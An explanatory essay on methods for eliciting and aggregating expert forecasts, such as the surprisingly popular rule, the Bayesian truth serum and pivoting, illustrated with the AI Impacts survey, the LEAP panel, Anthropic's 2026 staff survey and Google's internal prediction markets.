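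Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that governments now needed a full exploration of the uncertainty more than they needed agreement. Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* reprints much of their case. The previous assessment had given a figure for West Antarctica's possible contribution after 2100, but the 2007 summary didn't mention West Antarctica, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres. Recent observations had shown that the ice models were inadequate. Part of the Larsen B ice shelf had broken up in early 2002 and the glaciers behind it had sped up, which the models could not reproduce. Yet the new range for sea-level rise was narrower than the previous one and had a lower maximum.

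It's hard to know what individual scientists thought at the time, because the IPCC reported a range from models instead of collecting the scientists' own probabilities. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues said expert elicitation was available and would have been useful, particularly for West Antarctica. The full report discussed the limitations, and the summary acknowledged that the ice might contribute more, but policymakers tend to remember the figures. Oppenheimer, a lead author of several IPCC reports, discussed his doubts about its consensus process in an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Climate scientist questions consensus process*. According to the magazine, the panel sometimes leaves out contested items to get its main points across.

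*Science*, which had published the article, carried a letter disputing this account four months later. *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) called several of the article's statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the panel to understate the risk. The omission also has a fair defence, since a panel that can't estimate something may be right not to invent a number, but that is a reason to leave the top of the range open. The IPCC's next report, in 2013, allowed for rapid ice loss and raised the projections. This supports Oppenheimer and colleagues' view of what was missing, but not necessarily their explanation of why it was left out.

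Oppenheimer later studied why this happened with Jessica O'Reilly and Naomi Oreskes, in a paper whose abstract appears in Curry (2012), *On the rapid disintegration of projections*. From interviews and documents, they concluded that new evidence had made IPCC authors less certain about West Antarctica, but that the way the IPCC chose authors and divided them into writing groups had also mattered. Different choices about who wrote with whom might have produced a different consensus.

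### One survey with two dates

The 2023 AI Impacts survey produced two forecast dates, 2047 for machines being able to do every task and 2116 for every occupation. These dates should be close together, because occupations are made up of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than 60 years between answers to the tasks and occupations questions in all three of their surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and they don't know what causes it. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents reached the occupations question after estimating when AI would replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after naming a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem further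 off. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would replace workers, although they were asked only when machines could do the work.

Smaller changes in wording also moved the date. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The headline date combines the answers from both halves.

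| Question in the 2023 survey | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| All tasks, respondents name the years | 2040 |
| All tasks, respondents name the probabilities | 2057 |
| All tasks, both halves combined | 2047 |
| All occupations, both halves combined | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues put both dates in their abstract, but nearly all the articles in Adamczewski's small sample that quoted a date gave only the earlier one. Their readers would reasonably conclude that AI researchers as a group expect machines to overtake people in the 2040s. The later date in the same paper was enough to correct that impression, without waiting to see what happened.

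The respondents may have overestimated how much they agreed. Of the 671 asked how much they differed from the typical AI researcher on the date for all tasks, 44% said "not much" and 46% said "a moderate amount", despite the huge spread in the actual forecasts.

Different random groups answered the two questions in this survey, so no individual had contradicted herself and nobody had to explain the gap between the two dates. A facilitator meeting with each respondent could have asked about the contradiction. Neither date should be described as what experts think until the same people have answered both questions and reconciled their answers.

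### A panel asked to predict itself

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys more than 300 AI experts, published *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. It first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by the end of 2030, with AI outdoing any human software engineer and finding new cures for cancer, and a 28% chance of the slow scenario. But the organisers had asked what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the closest match to reality, not how likely each scenario was.

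"Rapid progress" is too vague to check against a statistic, so the organisers chose to resolve the question by the panel's own future vote. This gives them something to score, but it means the panellists are forecasting their colleagues' opinions rather than AI progress.

Suppose Asha and Ben are forecasting what share of the testers will say, at the end of 2028, that AI has transformed their work. Asha thinks there is a 23% chance that the change will be so obvious that everyone says yes, and that otherwise nobody will. Ben is sure the change will be unclear and about 23% will say yes. Both forecasts average 23%, but Asha gives a 23% chance that most of the team will say yes, and Ben gives almost none. If Asha reports the most likely share instead of the average, she will answer zero.

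Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, first objected that the report had left out the words "closest match". Someone who expects less progress than even the slow scenario describes must still pick one of the three scenarios, so choosing a scenario isn't the same as expecting it to happen. The institute quickly accepted this. Bouchard found it harder to persuade the institute that the answers were predicted vote shares, and passed that argument on to another forum writer, titotal, who set it out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute then changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

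Many experts may have skimmed the question and given their own probability anyway, in which case the original sentence was roughly right by accident. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether they did. The institute does deserve credit for summarizing the question in a footnote, where outsiders could compare it with the claim, and for correcting the claim after they did.

### Do extinction probabilities mislead?

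Later evidence revealed the errors about Iraq and the shuttle, and the wording of a question revealed the error about the panel. Neither check works well on the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on such numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster could convince a sceptic. An insurer can point to the accident records of similar drivers, but human extinction by AI has no comparable record. Forecasters have used animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, which Narayanan and Kapoor think provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from a trusted theory, but no such theory exists for AI. That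 leaves personal judgement, which may be no more than a guess. People are used to percentages that come from data, so a guess written as "10%" seems better supported than it is.

They also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts the release of open AI models burdens particular companies and people, and owes them an explanation they could accept. "Forecasters said 10%" doesn't explain the restriction. They object to such forecasts only as a basis for public policy, not as research or as a help to private decisions, and in a 2026 preface they say that being quantitative about forecasts is generally good. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

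Numbers are better than words for expressing probabilities because words can hide disagreement. Morgan describes an exercise in which senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on words proposed for its cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied between advisers by a factor of about 10,000, and some would call "likely" what others would call "not likely". They could have approved a sentence containing the word without noticing that they disagreed.

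Summarizing AI forecasts in words would also hide a lot. In the 2023 survey, 68.3% of researchers thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. They could fairly be called optimists, but 48% of them gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The numbers also depended on how the question was worded. Across wordings, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%.

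Numerical forecasts can also help people find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposing views for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. They then searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds. Neither group moved far, and one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute later surveyed its panel for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asking for the chance of a catastrophe under particular scenarios of AI progress. This helps separate people who expect slower progress from people who expect fast progress to be safe.

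This reply doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because a number can reveal a disagreement without being reliable enough to justify a law. Their objection applies most strongly when someone merges the numbers. The mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the mean of the log-odds gives 1.7%. A minister who hears only that "experts put the risk at 10%" is getting a figure that depends as much on the analyst's choice of formula as on the experts' views about AI. Hearing both original figures, along with each group's reasons, would show her that the experts have not settled the question.

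## Can a forecaster's own judgement be separated from the group's influence?

If one group puts a risk at 20% and another at 0.12%, those figures don't show how many people in each group worked out their own number. Nobody can observe that directly, but organisers can learn something about it by asking each person for a forecast more than once, or by asking what they expect the others to say, and comparing the answers.

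### Two estimates from each person

The simplest method is to record an independent estimate before anyone sees another answer and a revised estimate afterwards, as the IDEA protocol does. The organisers can then calculate how far each person moved towards the others:

shift = (revised − independent) ÷ (mean of the others' independent estimates − independent)

A shift of 0 means the forecaster kept her answer, and 1 means she adopted the others' average. In the worked IDEA example, Ben and Carla had shifts of 0. Dan went from 20 to 30 when the other three averaged 53, a shift of 0.3. Asha went from 70 to 50 when the others averaged 37, a shift of 0.6.

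This measure ranks Asha as the most easily led, although she had only corrected a misreading, so organisers have to read each shift alongside the written reason. A move towards the median suggests learning if the forecaster cites a new fact, as Dan did, but conformity is more likely if they give no new reason. The written reasons are not proof, because someone who gave way to the group can find a respectable argument afterwards. Organisers could get a cleaner comparison by collecting three estimates: one alone, one after people see only the others' numbers, and one after they read the reasons. A change in the second estimate can't come from a colleague's argument, because nobody has seen one yet.

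Researchers can control the evidence forecasters see more tightly when the forecasters are AI models, because no organiser can choose what ten human testers have read over the past year. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) had groups of three language models forecast 202 questions with known outcomes, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and forecast again. The researchers chose whether the models in a group were alike and whether they all had the same information.

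The form should also let people leave the first answer blank. A tester who has no view but must give a number will probably copy someone else's, and the organisers will record it as an independent estimate. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* gave participants an incentive to admit when they were unsure. Many still gave wrong answers confidently, which the researchers attributed more to group interaction and individual confidence than to a lack of competence.

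Two-stage recording can't remove influence that came before the exercise. Ben's shift of 0 could mean that he has a firm view of his own, or that he absorbed the group's view months ago.

### The surprisingly popular answer

People often know which of their beliefs are common, even if they can't say where they got them. Several methods use this knowledge by also asking each person to predict how the others will answer.

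Suppose a company asks its large staff whether AI will meet the ticket target by the end of 2028. The public evidence is encouraging, so 60% of them will lean towards yes even if the right answer is no, and 90% will if it is yes. The staff know these percentages and start out thinking the two answers equally likely, but each sees only her own evidence. Someone who leans towards yes will then expect 78% of her colleagues to vote yes, and someone who leans towards no will expect 66%.

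| | If the right answer is no | If the right answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 60% | 90% |
| Average prediction of that share | 73% | 77% |

Most people vote yes in both cases, so the majority vote doesn't show which case is true. The average prediction is about 75% yes in both cases, because people who don't know which case they are in predict something in between. If only 60% vote yes, then no got more votes than people predicted and is the right answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, call this the "surprisingly popular" answer and use the same percentages for a biased coin.

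One real example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large and historic city. The minority who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they also expect to be outnumbered. Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't fix the result, since both sides were about equally sure. Prelec and colleagues also show that it can't be a general solution, using two imaginary questions. Two thirds of people vote yes on both, and each side's confidence is the same in both, yet the right answer is no to the first and yes to the second. People expect 81% to vote yes on the first question but only 42% on the second, so their predictions distinguish the two.

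The researchers tested the rule on 490 items. Students answered questions about state capitals, online workers answered trivia, dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and both students and gallery professionals judged the prices of artworks. Overall, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for trivia. The trivia players mostly predicted that votes would split fairly evenly, so the rule had few surprising results to use.

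Judging the art prices most resembles forecasting. Every voter knows that expensive paintings are rare and uses that fact, so a vote counts it once per voter. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but the majority of the panel got this right only 10% of the time. The rule corrected for this by accepting a high price when about 25% of the panel voted for it. Staff at an AI company who all start from the same well-known chart may have a similar problem.

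The choice of questions probably makes the rule look better than it would on other questions. Each capital question named the state's most populous city, which is a tempting wrong answer in many states. The researchers also chose the 80 trivia questions so that the majority in a pilot had been wrong on about half of them. On questions where majorities are usually right, the rule has fewer errors to correct and more chances to overturn a good answer.

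The rule can also find only the answer that best fits the evidence people have. Prelec and colleagues suggest stating this limit in the question by asking what is more likely "given current evidence". That wording would suit a question about AI in 2035, although it makes clear that the answer may be wrong.

### A reward for honesty

None of this helps if people are afraid to give their own opinion in the first place. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in *Science* in 2004, pays them to give it. Each person answers the question and predicts how the others will answer. Her prediction earns points for accuracy, and her answer earns

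ln(actual share who gave that answer ÷ average predicted share)

The method takes the geometric mean of the predictions, and an answer's score is positive when it is more common than people predicted. In the ticket example, someone who leans towards no can expect 0.17 points for saying no and −0.12 for saying yes. Someone who leans towards yes can expect 0.02 for saying yes and −0.33 for saying no. Honest answers score better because a person's own opinion is a small piece of evidence about how common it is, so she expects it to be a little more common than the average colleague predicts. Under the surprisingly popular rule, someone who wants yes to win can help it by predicting very few yes votes. The scoring discourages this because her prediction would score badly.

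The guarantee assumes that the group is large and its other members answer honestly. A tester must also care more about the points than about what her manager thinks of her, so the organisers still have to keep answers confidential. Even then, she earns points for reporting the opinion she sincerely holds, which she may have picked up from the head of engineering.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method mainly by asking people what they recognised. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page lists applications to art, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting. The political forecasting work was part of the same American intelligence programme as the tournament that the Good Judgment Project entered. These uses are quite different from asking employees whether they doubt their employer's timeline.

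### Pivoting

The surprisingly popular rule picks yes or no, but most AI forecasts are probabilities, dates or quantities. Palley and Soll proposed a correction for numerical forecasts, called pivoting, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019). Each person gives a forecast and guesses the average of everyone else's. In its simplest form, the correction is

corrected forecast = mean forecast + (mean forecast − mean guess about the others)

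If the mean forecast is 60% and people guess on average that the others will say 70%, the corrected forecast is 60 + (60 − 70) = 50%.

To see why this can work, suppose a large staff is forecasting what percentage of tickets AI will close. Everyone has read the same consultant's report, which gives a figure of 80%. Each person has also run a private trial of an AI agent, and the trials average 40%, the true figure. Everyone gives the report and their own trial equal weight, so the mean forecast is 60%. Averaging cancels out the individual errors in the trials but leaves the report's error, because every forecast includes it, however many people answer.

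Each person now guesses what her colleagues will forecast. She knows they have read the report but hasn't seen their trials, so her best guess of what those trials suggest is her own forecast. These forecasts average 60% across the staff, so the mean guess is halfway between the report's 80% and 60%, or 70%. The report has raised the guesses more than the forecasts, so the gap between 70% and 60% shows that its influence was upward.

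The corrected forecast of 50% is still above the true 40%. To remove the whole error, the organisers would have to divide the gap by the weight people give to private evidence, which is 0.5 here, and subtract 20 points instead of 10. They rarely know that weight. The simple version, "minimal pivoting", subtracts only the gap itself, as if the weight were 1, which is the smallest correction the model allows. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) doubles the gap instead, which happens to give 40% in this example. Rilling proves that, in the model, doubling is the largest correction that can never be expected to do worse than the plain average in a large crowd.

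Rilling compared the methods on 12 existing datasets. The table shows the reduction in root mean squared error, a measure of typical error size, for seven of them.

| Question | Minimal pivoting | Doubled correction |
|---|---|---|
| Biased coins, everyone has private evidence | 29% | 30% |
| Biased coins, only some people have private evidence | 16% | 27% |
| Grocery prices | 7% | 13% |
| Calories in pictured food | 5% | 9% |
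| True-or-false science, hardest level | 4% | 8% |
| Basketball winners, round of 16 | 2% | 3% |
| Basketball winners, round of 64 | 1% | 1% |

Pivoting did best on the coins, where the experimenters had built the evidence to fit the theory. It did worst on basketball, the only case in which people were predicting future events. (Part of that is unavoidable, because games depend on luck and even perfect probabilities would leave a large error.)

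People also don't reason as ideally as the method assumes. In an appendix to their coin experiment, Palley and Soll found that both people's forecasts and their guesses about others' forecasts drifted towards 50%, perhaps because people expect coins to be fair. Pivoting therefore helped most with nearly fair coins and less with very biased ones. AI researchers may also be poor at guessing what their peers think, since those in the 2023 AI Impacts survey seem to have overestimated how much they agreed with each other.

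### Other uses of the same guesses

*Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) weights each forecaster in proportion to the distance between her own forecast and her guess about the others' forecasts. If Carla says 30% and expects her colleagues to say 70%, she probably knows something they don't. If Dan says 70% and expects his colleagues to say the same, he adds nothing to what the group already knows and gets no weight. The method removes people who repeat the group's view, but it also gives a lot of weight to cranks who know that others disagree with them.

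After extremising, the method scored 6.6 points higher than a plain average and 4.2 points higher than minimal pivoting on a 100-point version of the Brier score. The test used 500 true-or-false statements from American school science, and the 459 participants came from an online labour market.

Peker and Wilkening (2024), in *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs*, instead use the guesses to estimate the belief that everyone started from. Someone with no private evidence should expect the others' average forecast to match her own. The researchers therefore fit a line relating people's forecasts to their guesses and find the point where the two are equal. This starting belief can change the direction in which extremising moves a forecast. Suppose the mean forecast is 60% but the shared starting belief was 70%. Ordinary extremising with a multiplier of 1.5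 raises the forecast to 65%. Applying the same multiplier to the distance from 70% lowers it to about 55%, the direction in which private evidence had moved people. On general knowledge, sport and art prices, this approach was generally better calibrated than the alternatives, and minimal pivoting again looked too cautious.

### Can these corrections work for AI timelines?

Most of the tests used questions whose answers were already known or would be known within weeks. Nobody has shown that the corrections improve forecasts of a technology ten years ahead, and testing that would take ten years.

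These methods will probably also work less well at a company whose staff talk constantly, because they all depend on a gap between what people think and what they expect others to think. If everyone has copied the same number and knows it, their forecasts will equal their guesses about others' forecasts, and pivoting will return the consensus unchanged. Pivoting can reduce the influence of shared information only if the answers still reflect some private evidence, and that evidence must be right on average. If every tester has tried the AI agent only on easy tickets, the correction will move the forecast towards a different error.

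*A many-designs study of 516 algorithms* (König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It tested rules for combining forecasts, submitted by 129 research teams, over six months on economics, politics, climate and sport, using forecasts from 1,182 people. Some rules beat the mean and median, mostly in politics and climate, but the teams were overconfident about their own entries. No feature of a rule consistently explained its success. The main exception was the use of past outcomes, which was associated with greater accuracy in politics and climate, but forecasters of advanced AI have very few relevant outcomes to use.

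Asking staff what they think their colleagues will say takes little effort, and the answers are worth keeping beside the forecasts. A large gap between the two is a good reason to find out what people know or have been reluctant to say. Replacing the plain average with a corrected one would be premature. The organisers also need to label the two sets of answers clearly, since the Forecasting Research Institute once reported predictions of its panel's votes as if they were probabilities of events.

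### Tracing the sources

An easier aid is to ask each person what their forecast is based on and trace each answer to its origin. This might show that ten testers' forecasts rest on only three sources: six rely on METR's chart of task lengths (two cite it directly and four cite newsletters or podcasts that repeat it), three rely on the company's ticket logs, and one relies on a week spent trying an AI agent on payment tests.

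Counting sources instead of forecasters can change the result. If the six forecasters who rely on the chart say 80%, the three who read the logs say 50% and the one who ran the trial says 30%, the mean of the ten forecasts is 66%. Giving each source equal weight lowers the mean to about 53%, because each source then counts once, however many forecasters used it. The lower figure isn't necessarily better, since one source may deserve far more trust than another, and people who use the same chart may still reason about it differently.

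Collecting the sources before any discussion helps. Tausczik and Boons, in *Distributed Knowledge in Crowds*, describe a well-documented pattern in which groups tend to concentrate on information their members already share. The tester who tried the payment tests may never mention them in a meeting about METR's chart. Organisers shouldn't expect too much from sharing such facts, though, because groups that share information before judging have mostly not shown dramatic gains in accuracy, as Hastie, Burrows and Xia (2016) note in *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments*.

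Source lists can also mislead, because people may cite the evidence that sounds best instead of what persuaded them. For example, a tester who took an estimate of "two years" from the head of engineering can easily list METR as the source.

Organisers could also ask a forecaster directly, "What would you have said if you had never heard your colleagues' views?" She can still use facts she learned from them, because the question asks only for her independent impression. A large difference between this answer and her ordinary forecast shows that she knows she is deferring, and roughly by how much. A small difference shows very little, because people can misjudge their own conformity, as Asch's students did only minutes afterwards. A tester who has worked in the same office for three years would have to imagine a career in which she read other things and had other friends, and she may also want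 to seem independent.

A company can learn more about a particular influence by varying when people answer. It could ask a randomly chosen half of the staff for their forecasts before the chief executive's next talk on AI timelines, and ask the other half the day after. If the second group's median date is a year earlier than the first's, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the talk probably caused the difference. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of what the chief executive said in previous years.

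## What do AI developers' staff predict, and what may bias them?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, polled its staff in August 2026 and published their forecasts beside those of the American public. The results show how far apart the two groups are, but they can't isolate the effect of any one speech by the chief executive on staff forecasts, because Anthropic polled its staff only once.

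### The Anthropic survey

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,334 Anthropic staff with 10,980 US adults. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the paper and its appendix, describes the design. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed the public from 11 to 23 August through an opt-in online panel, then weighted the answers to match the adult population. Anthropic surveyed its own staff across all departments from 9 to 12 August and did not weight their answers.

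The public and the staff were asked mostly the same questions, but the public could answer "don't know", while the staff could only skip a question. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public said they didn't know, and the researchers left them out of the reported percentages. If 15% gave that answer to a question, a reported 39% would be 33% of everyone who saw it.

| Question | Anthropic staff | US public |
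|---|---|---|
| Think AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own working hours that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% (workers) |
| Think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | over half | 5% (workers) |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

NDTV and TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian report, both give the number of staff who answered but not the number Anthropic asked. If only half the staff answered, the share of the whole company that expects a Nobel-level discovery could be anywhere from 46% to 96%. The true figure is unlikely to be near 46%, but 91% may be too high, because people who find AI forecasts exciting may be more willing to fill in a poll about them.

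The researchers calculated the 17.1% growth figure by putting staff's answers into an economic model that Anthropic had published in September, so it depends on the company's model as well as on the staff's beliefs. Nobody at Anthropic forecast that figure directly. Each person gave five answers, about AI's future abilities, how widely employers will adopt it, how far it will work without people, how much time it saves and how easily displaced workers will find new jobs. An economy growing at 17.1% a year would double in about four and a half years, and one growing at 5.4% would take about 13.

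The Dutch economist Servaas Storm disputes that model. In Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, an opinion article, he says that very fast growth and mass unemployment can't occur together, because people without jobs can't buy what the economy produces. Most Anthropic staff expect this combination, with US unemployment above 12% in 2030, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report. Storm may underrate spending by businesses and shareholders, but his objection is a reason to trust the 17.1% less than the answers that produced it.

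### A share of people is not a probability

When the survey asked staff when AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery, 91% chose a date of 2030 or earlier. This does not mean there is a 91% chance of such a discovery by 2030.

The survey didn't collect probabilities, so the averages could be very different from the shares. Here are two invented possibilities.

| Chance given by people who say "by 2030" | Chance given by everyone else | Staff average | Public average |
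|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 87% | 40% |
| 60% | 40% | 58% | 48% |

In both rows, 91% of staff and 39% of the public say "by 2030", but the two groups are 47 points apart in the first row and only 10 in the second. The question about working hours is better evidence of a large gap, because each person answered with an amount.

Staff were asked whether AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery, even if nobody uses it to do so, but NDTV's report begins by saying that they expect AI "to make" one. Nobel committees often wait decades to honour a discovery, so scoring these answers in 2030 would require another way to decide what counts as Nobel-level.

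### Why do staff expect faster progress?

AI developers' staff and the public largely agree about what AI can do today. TecnoAndroid reports that about a quarter of each group think a current system can design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a skilled professional. But nine in ten staff think AI will be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public think AI will never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

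Several causes could produce this pattern, and each needs a different comparison to test it.

| Possible cause | How it could make staff forecasts earlier | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Staff have seen abilities that the public hasn't | Staff with early access and staff without it |
| Heavier use | Staff see AI do more of their own work | Outsiders who use AI just as much |
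| Self-selection | People who expect fast progress apply for the jobs | New staff in their first week and similar workers elsewhere |
| Shared culture | Staff keep hearing the same forecasts from colleagues and leaders | The same people when they join and a year later |
| Financial interest | Staff gain if investors expect fast progress | Staff who own shares and staff who don't |

Staff often try models before release, according to IT之家. TecnoAndroid argues that this access can't explain the gap, because it should also have raised their opinion of present abilities. That is a good argument against the idea that staff are reacting to one impressive unreleased model. It is weaker if access has taught them how fast models improve. An engineer who has tried every new model for three years could agree with the public about today's models and still know more about the trend. Staff may also have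 considered only released models when answering about the present.

Heavier use of AI explains some of the gap between Anthropic staff and the public. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% think it will be able to do at least seven of the survey's eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of people who have never used it and 96% of Anthropic staff. The tasks range from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Americans in computing, engineering and science who regularly use AI expect it to be able to do 40% of their own work, which is 12 points more than the average American worker expects but 35 points less than Anthropic staff expect.

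However, "regular use" outside Anthropic may be far lighter than use inside it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Few of the outsiders in the survey are likely to use AI that much, so heavier use could explain more of the gap than these comparisons suggest. It may matter most for the growth figures, since the Korean summary says beliefs about time savings contributed most to the difference between 5.4% and 17.1%. (The next section asks how far to trust staff reports of time saved.)

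Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) linked Claude users' survey answers to records of how they used Claude. Those who used it in the most automated way expected AI to take on more of their tasks over the next year. Their experience may have raised their expectations, or their expectations may have led them to delegate more. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

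The best clue about self-selection comes from people who mostly have no connection to Anthropic. Within 48 hours of the company putting its economic scenarios online, 23,075 visitors from 146 countries had taken a shorter version of the survey. Their answers implied growth of 12.5%, about three fifths of the way from the public's figure to the staff's. Most of them presumably had no access to unreleased models and no Anthropic shares, so the result suggests that much of the gap would exist even if the staff worked elsewhere. It doesn't isolate self-selection, because people who seek out a website about AI and the economy probably use AI more than average and read some of the same things as the staff. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* also found in 2024 that the predictions of AI experts in general were far from the public's.

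The influence of shared culture is harder to test. In a lecture at Oxford in May 2026, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that AI, working with people, could help make a Nobel-worthy discovery within 12 months, according to Mediafax's *Risc existențial. Anthropic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea depăși oamenii*. Three months later, the company asked its staff when AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery. Many of them must have known Clark's view, but he may also have formed it by talking to them. Either way, the 1,334 answers probably contain far fewer independent judgements.

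Staff did not overrate present abilities, though financial interest would give them a reason to. It could still bias their forecasts, because nobody can check a claim about 2030 for years, while anyone can check a claim about the present. Deliberate exaggeration seems unlikely, since one answer among 1,334 hardly affects anyone's share value. Wishful thinking is more plausible, because people can believe what suits them without intending to mislead anyone.

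### Prediction markets inside Google

Google's internal prediction markets, which began in 2005, provide some evidence on the causes that Anthropic's survey couldn't test. In such a market, staff trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so a contract's price can serve as the group's probability. The forecasts are dated and have known outcomes, so researchers can measure bias instead of guessing at it from people's motives.

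*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) studied two and a half years of trading in Google's internal prediction markets. The clearest bias was optimism. In a hypothetical example, optimistic traders might price a successful launch at 70% when such launches succeed 55% of the time. Newly hired staff took the optimistic side of trades, and the bias was significantly stronger on days when Google's share price was rising.

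The result for new staff suggests that people can already be optimistic when they join, without years of exposure to company culture. New staff may also not have learned yet how often projects slip. The result for share prices is the closest evidence here for an effect of financial interest, although a rising price could also put people in a good mood. In either case, a company that polls its staff in the week after a successful product launch may get earlier dates than it would have a month before.

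Cowgill and colleagues also found strong correlations between the trades of people who sat within a few feet of each other. Sitting close together predicted similar trades better than friendship did, according to a press report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Prediction markets at Google* (2008). The researchers had records of office moves, which they could use to check whether like-minded people had chosen neighbouring desks. *The flow of information at the Googleplex* (2008), a blog post about the study, says the correlation began shortly after people started sitting near each other, which points to influence between neighbours.

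The researchers took this influence as a sign that information travels most easily between neighbours, and a trader who hears useful news from the next desk may forecast better. But an organiser who treats the two traders' forecasts as independent will count the same news twice. If the ten software testers share a room, the organiser may learn more about whose forecasts are correlated from where the testers sit than from the company's organisation chart.

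Cowgill and colleagues noted in their 2009 study that the traders weren't typical of Google's workforce, since engineers and other quantitatively minded staff took part more and did better. The results therefore describe a group much like an AI developer's technical staff, but are weaker evidence about its lawyers and salespeople, whom Anthropic's poll included.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) extended the work to Ford and an anonymous producer of basic materials. The markets beat the forecasts of the companies' own experts, reducing mean squared error by up to 25%, which makes the typical error up to about 13% smaller. Ford's markets, like Google's, had an optimism bias, but the biases generally shrank over time. Experienced traders and those with good records bet against them, and less skilled traders dropped out. Other companies had less success, and Asterisk's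 *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes the overall record of corporate markets as mixed.

So staff can be biased and still forecast better than the people their company would otherwise ask. The improvement over time is less encouraging for long-range AI forecasts, because traders learn from contracts that have settled. Traders on a contract about a discovery by 2030 could wait years to find out they were wrong, and those who forecast such questions badly would keep trading until then.

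Optimism about the company also means something different at an AI developer. Someone at Ford can expect the company to do well without expecting cars to change much, but for Anthropic's staff, fast progress in AI and success for the company are almost the same thing. An optimism bias like the one at Google would therefore make their forecasts of AI too early, although nobody can infer from Google's markets by how many years. (A later section looks at whether insiders' forecasts have in fact been too early.)

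The headcount forecast in the Anthropic poll should be checked for this bias. NDTV reports that 95% of staff expect the company's own headcount to grow within a year, while most expect US unemployment to reach nearly three times its current 4.2% by 2030. Both forecasts could be right, since they cover different periods and a fast-growing company can hire while others cut jobs. Anthropic could score the headcount forecast in August 2027, when the year ends.

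### Incentives to overstate and understate

Executives have stronger incentives than a tester or a lawyer answering a poll, because their statements reach customers, investors and governments. A company that sells AI benefits if customers expect AI to improve quickly. According to Truthdig's article, Anthropic's filing for its share sale implied a possible market of $40 trillion a year, based on the economic value of the world's knowledge workers. A poll in which staff expect AI to be able to do three quarters of their work supports that pitch, though it also alarms people who do such work.

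Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian story in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the companion report by Wilmers and colleagues, shortly before the expected listing. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, gave a different reason for publishing the survey. IT之家 quotes him as saying that Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so what happens there may later happen elsewhere. This claim could be true and also serve as advertising for the company. Mediafax reports that critics also accuse Anthropic of talking up danger to justify strict rules that would favour it. If they are right, the company would have another reason to predict powerful AI soon.

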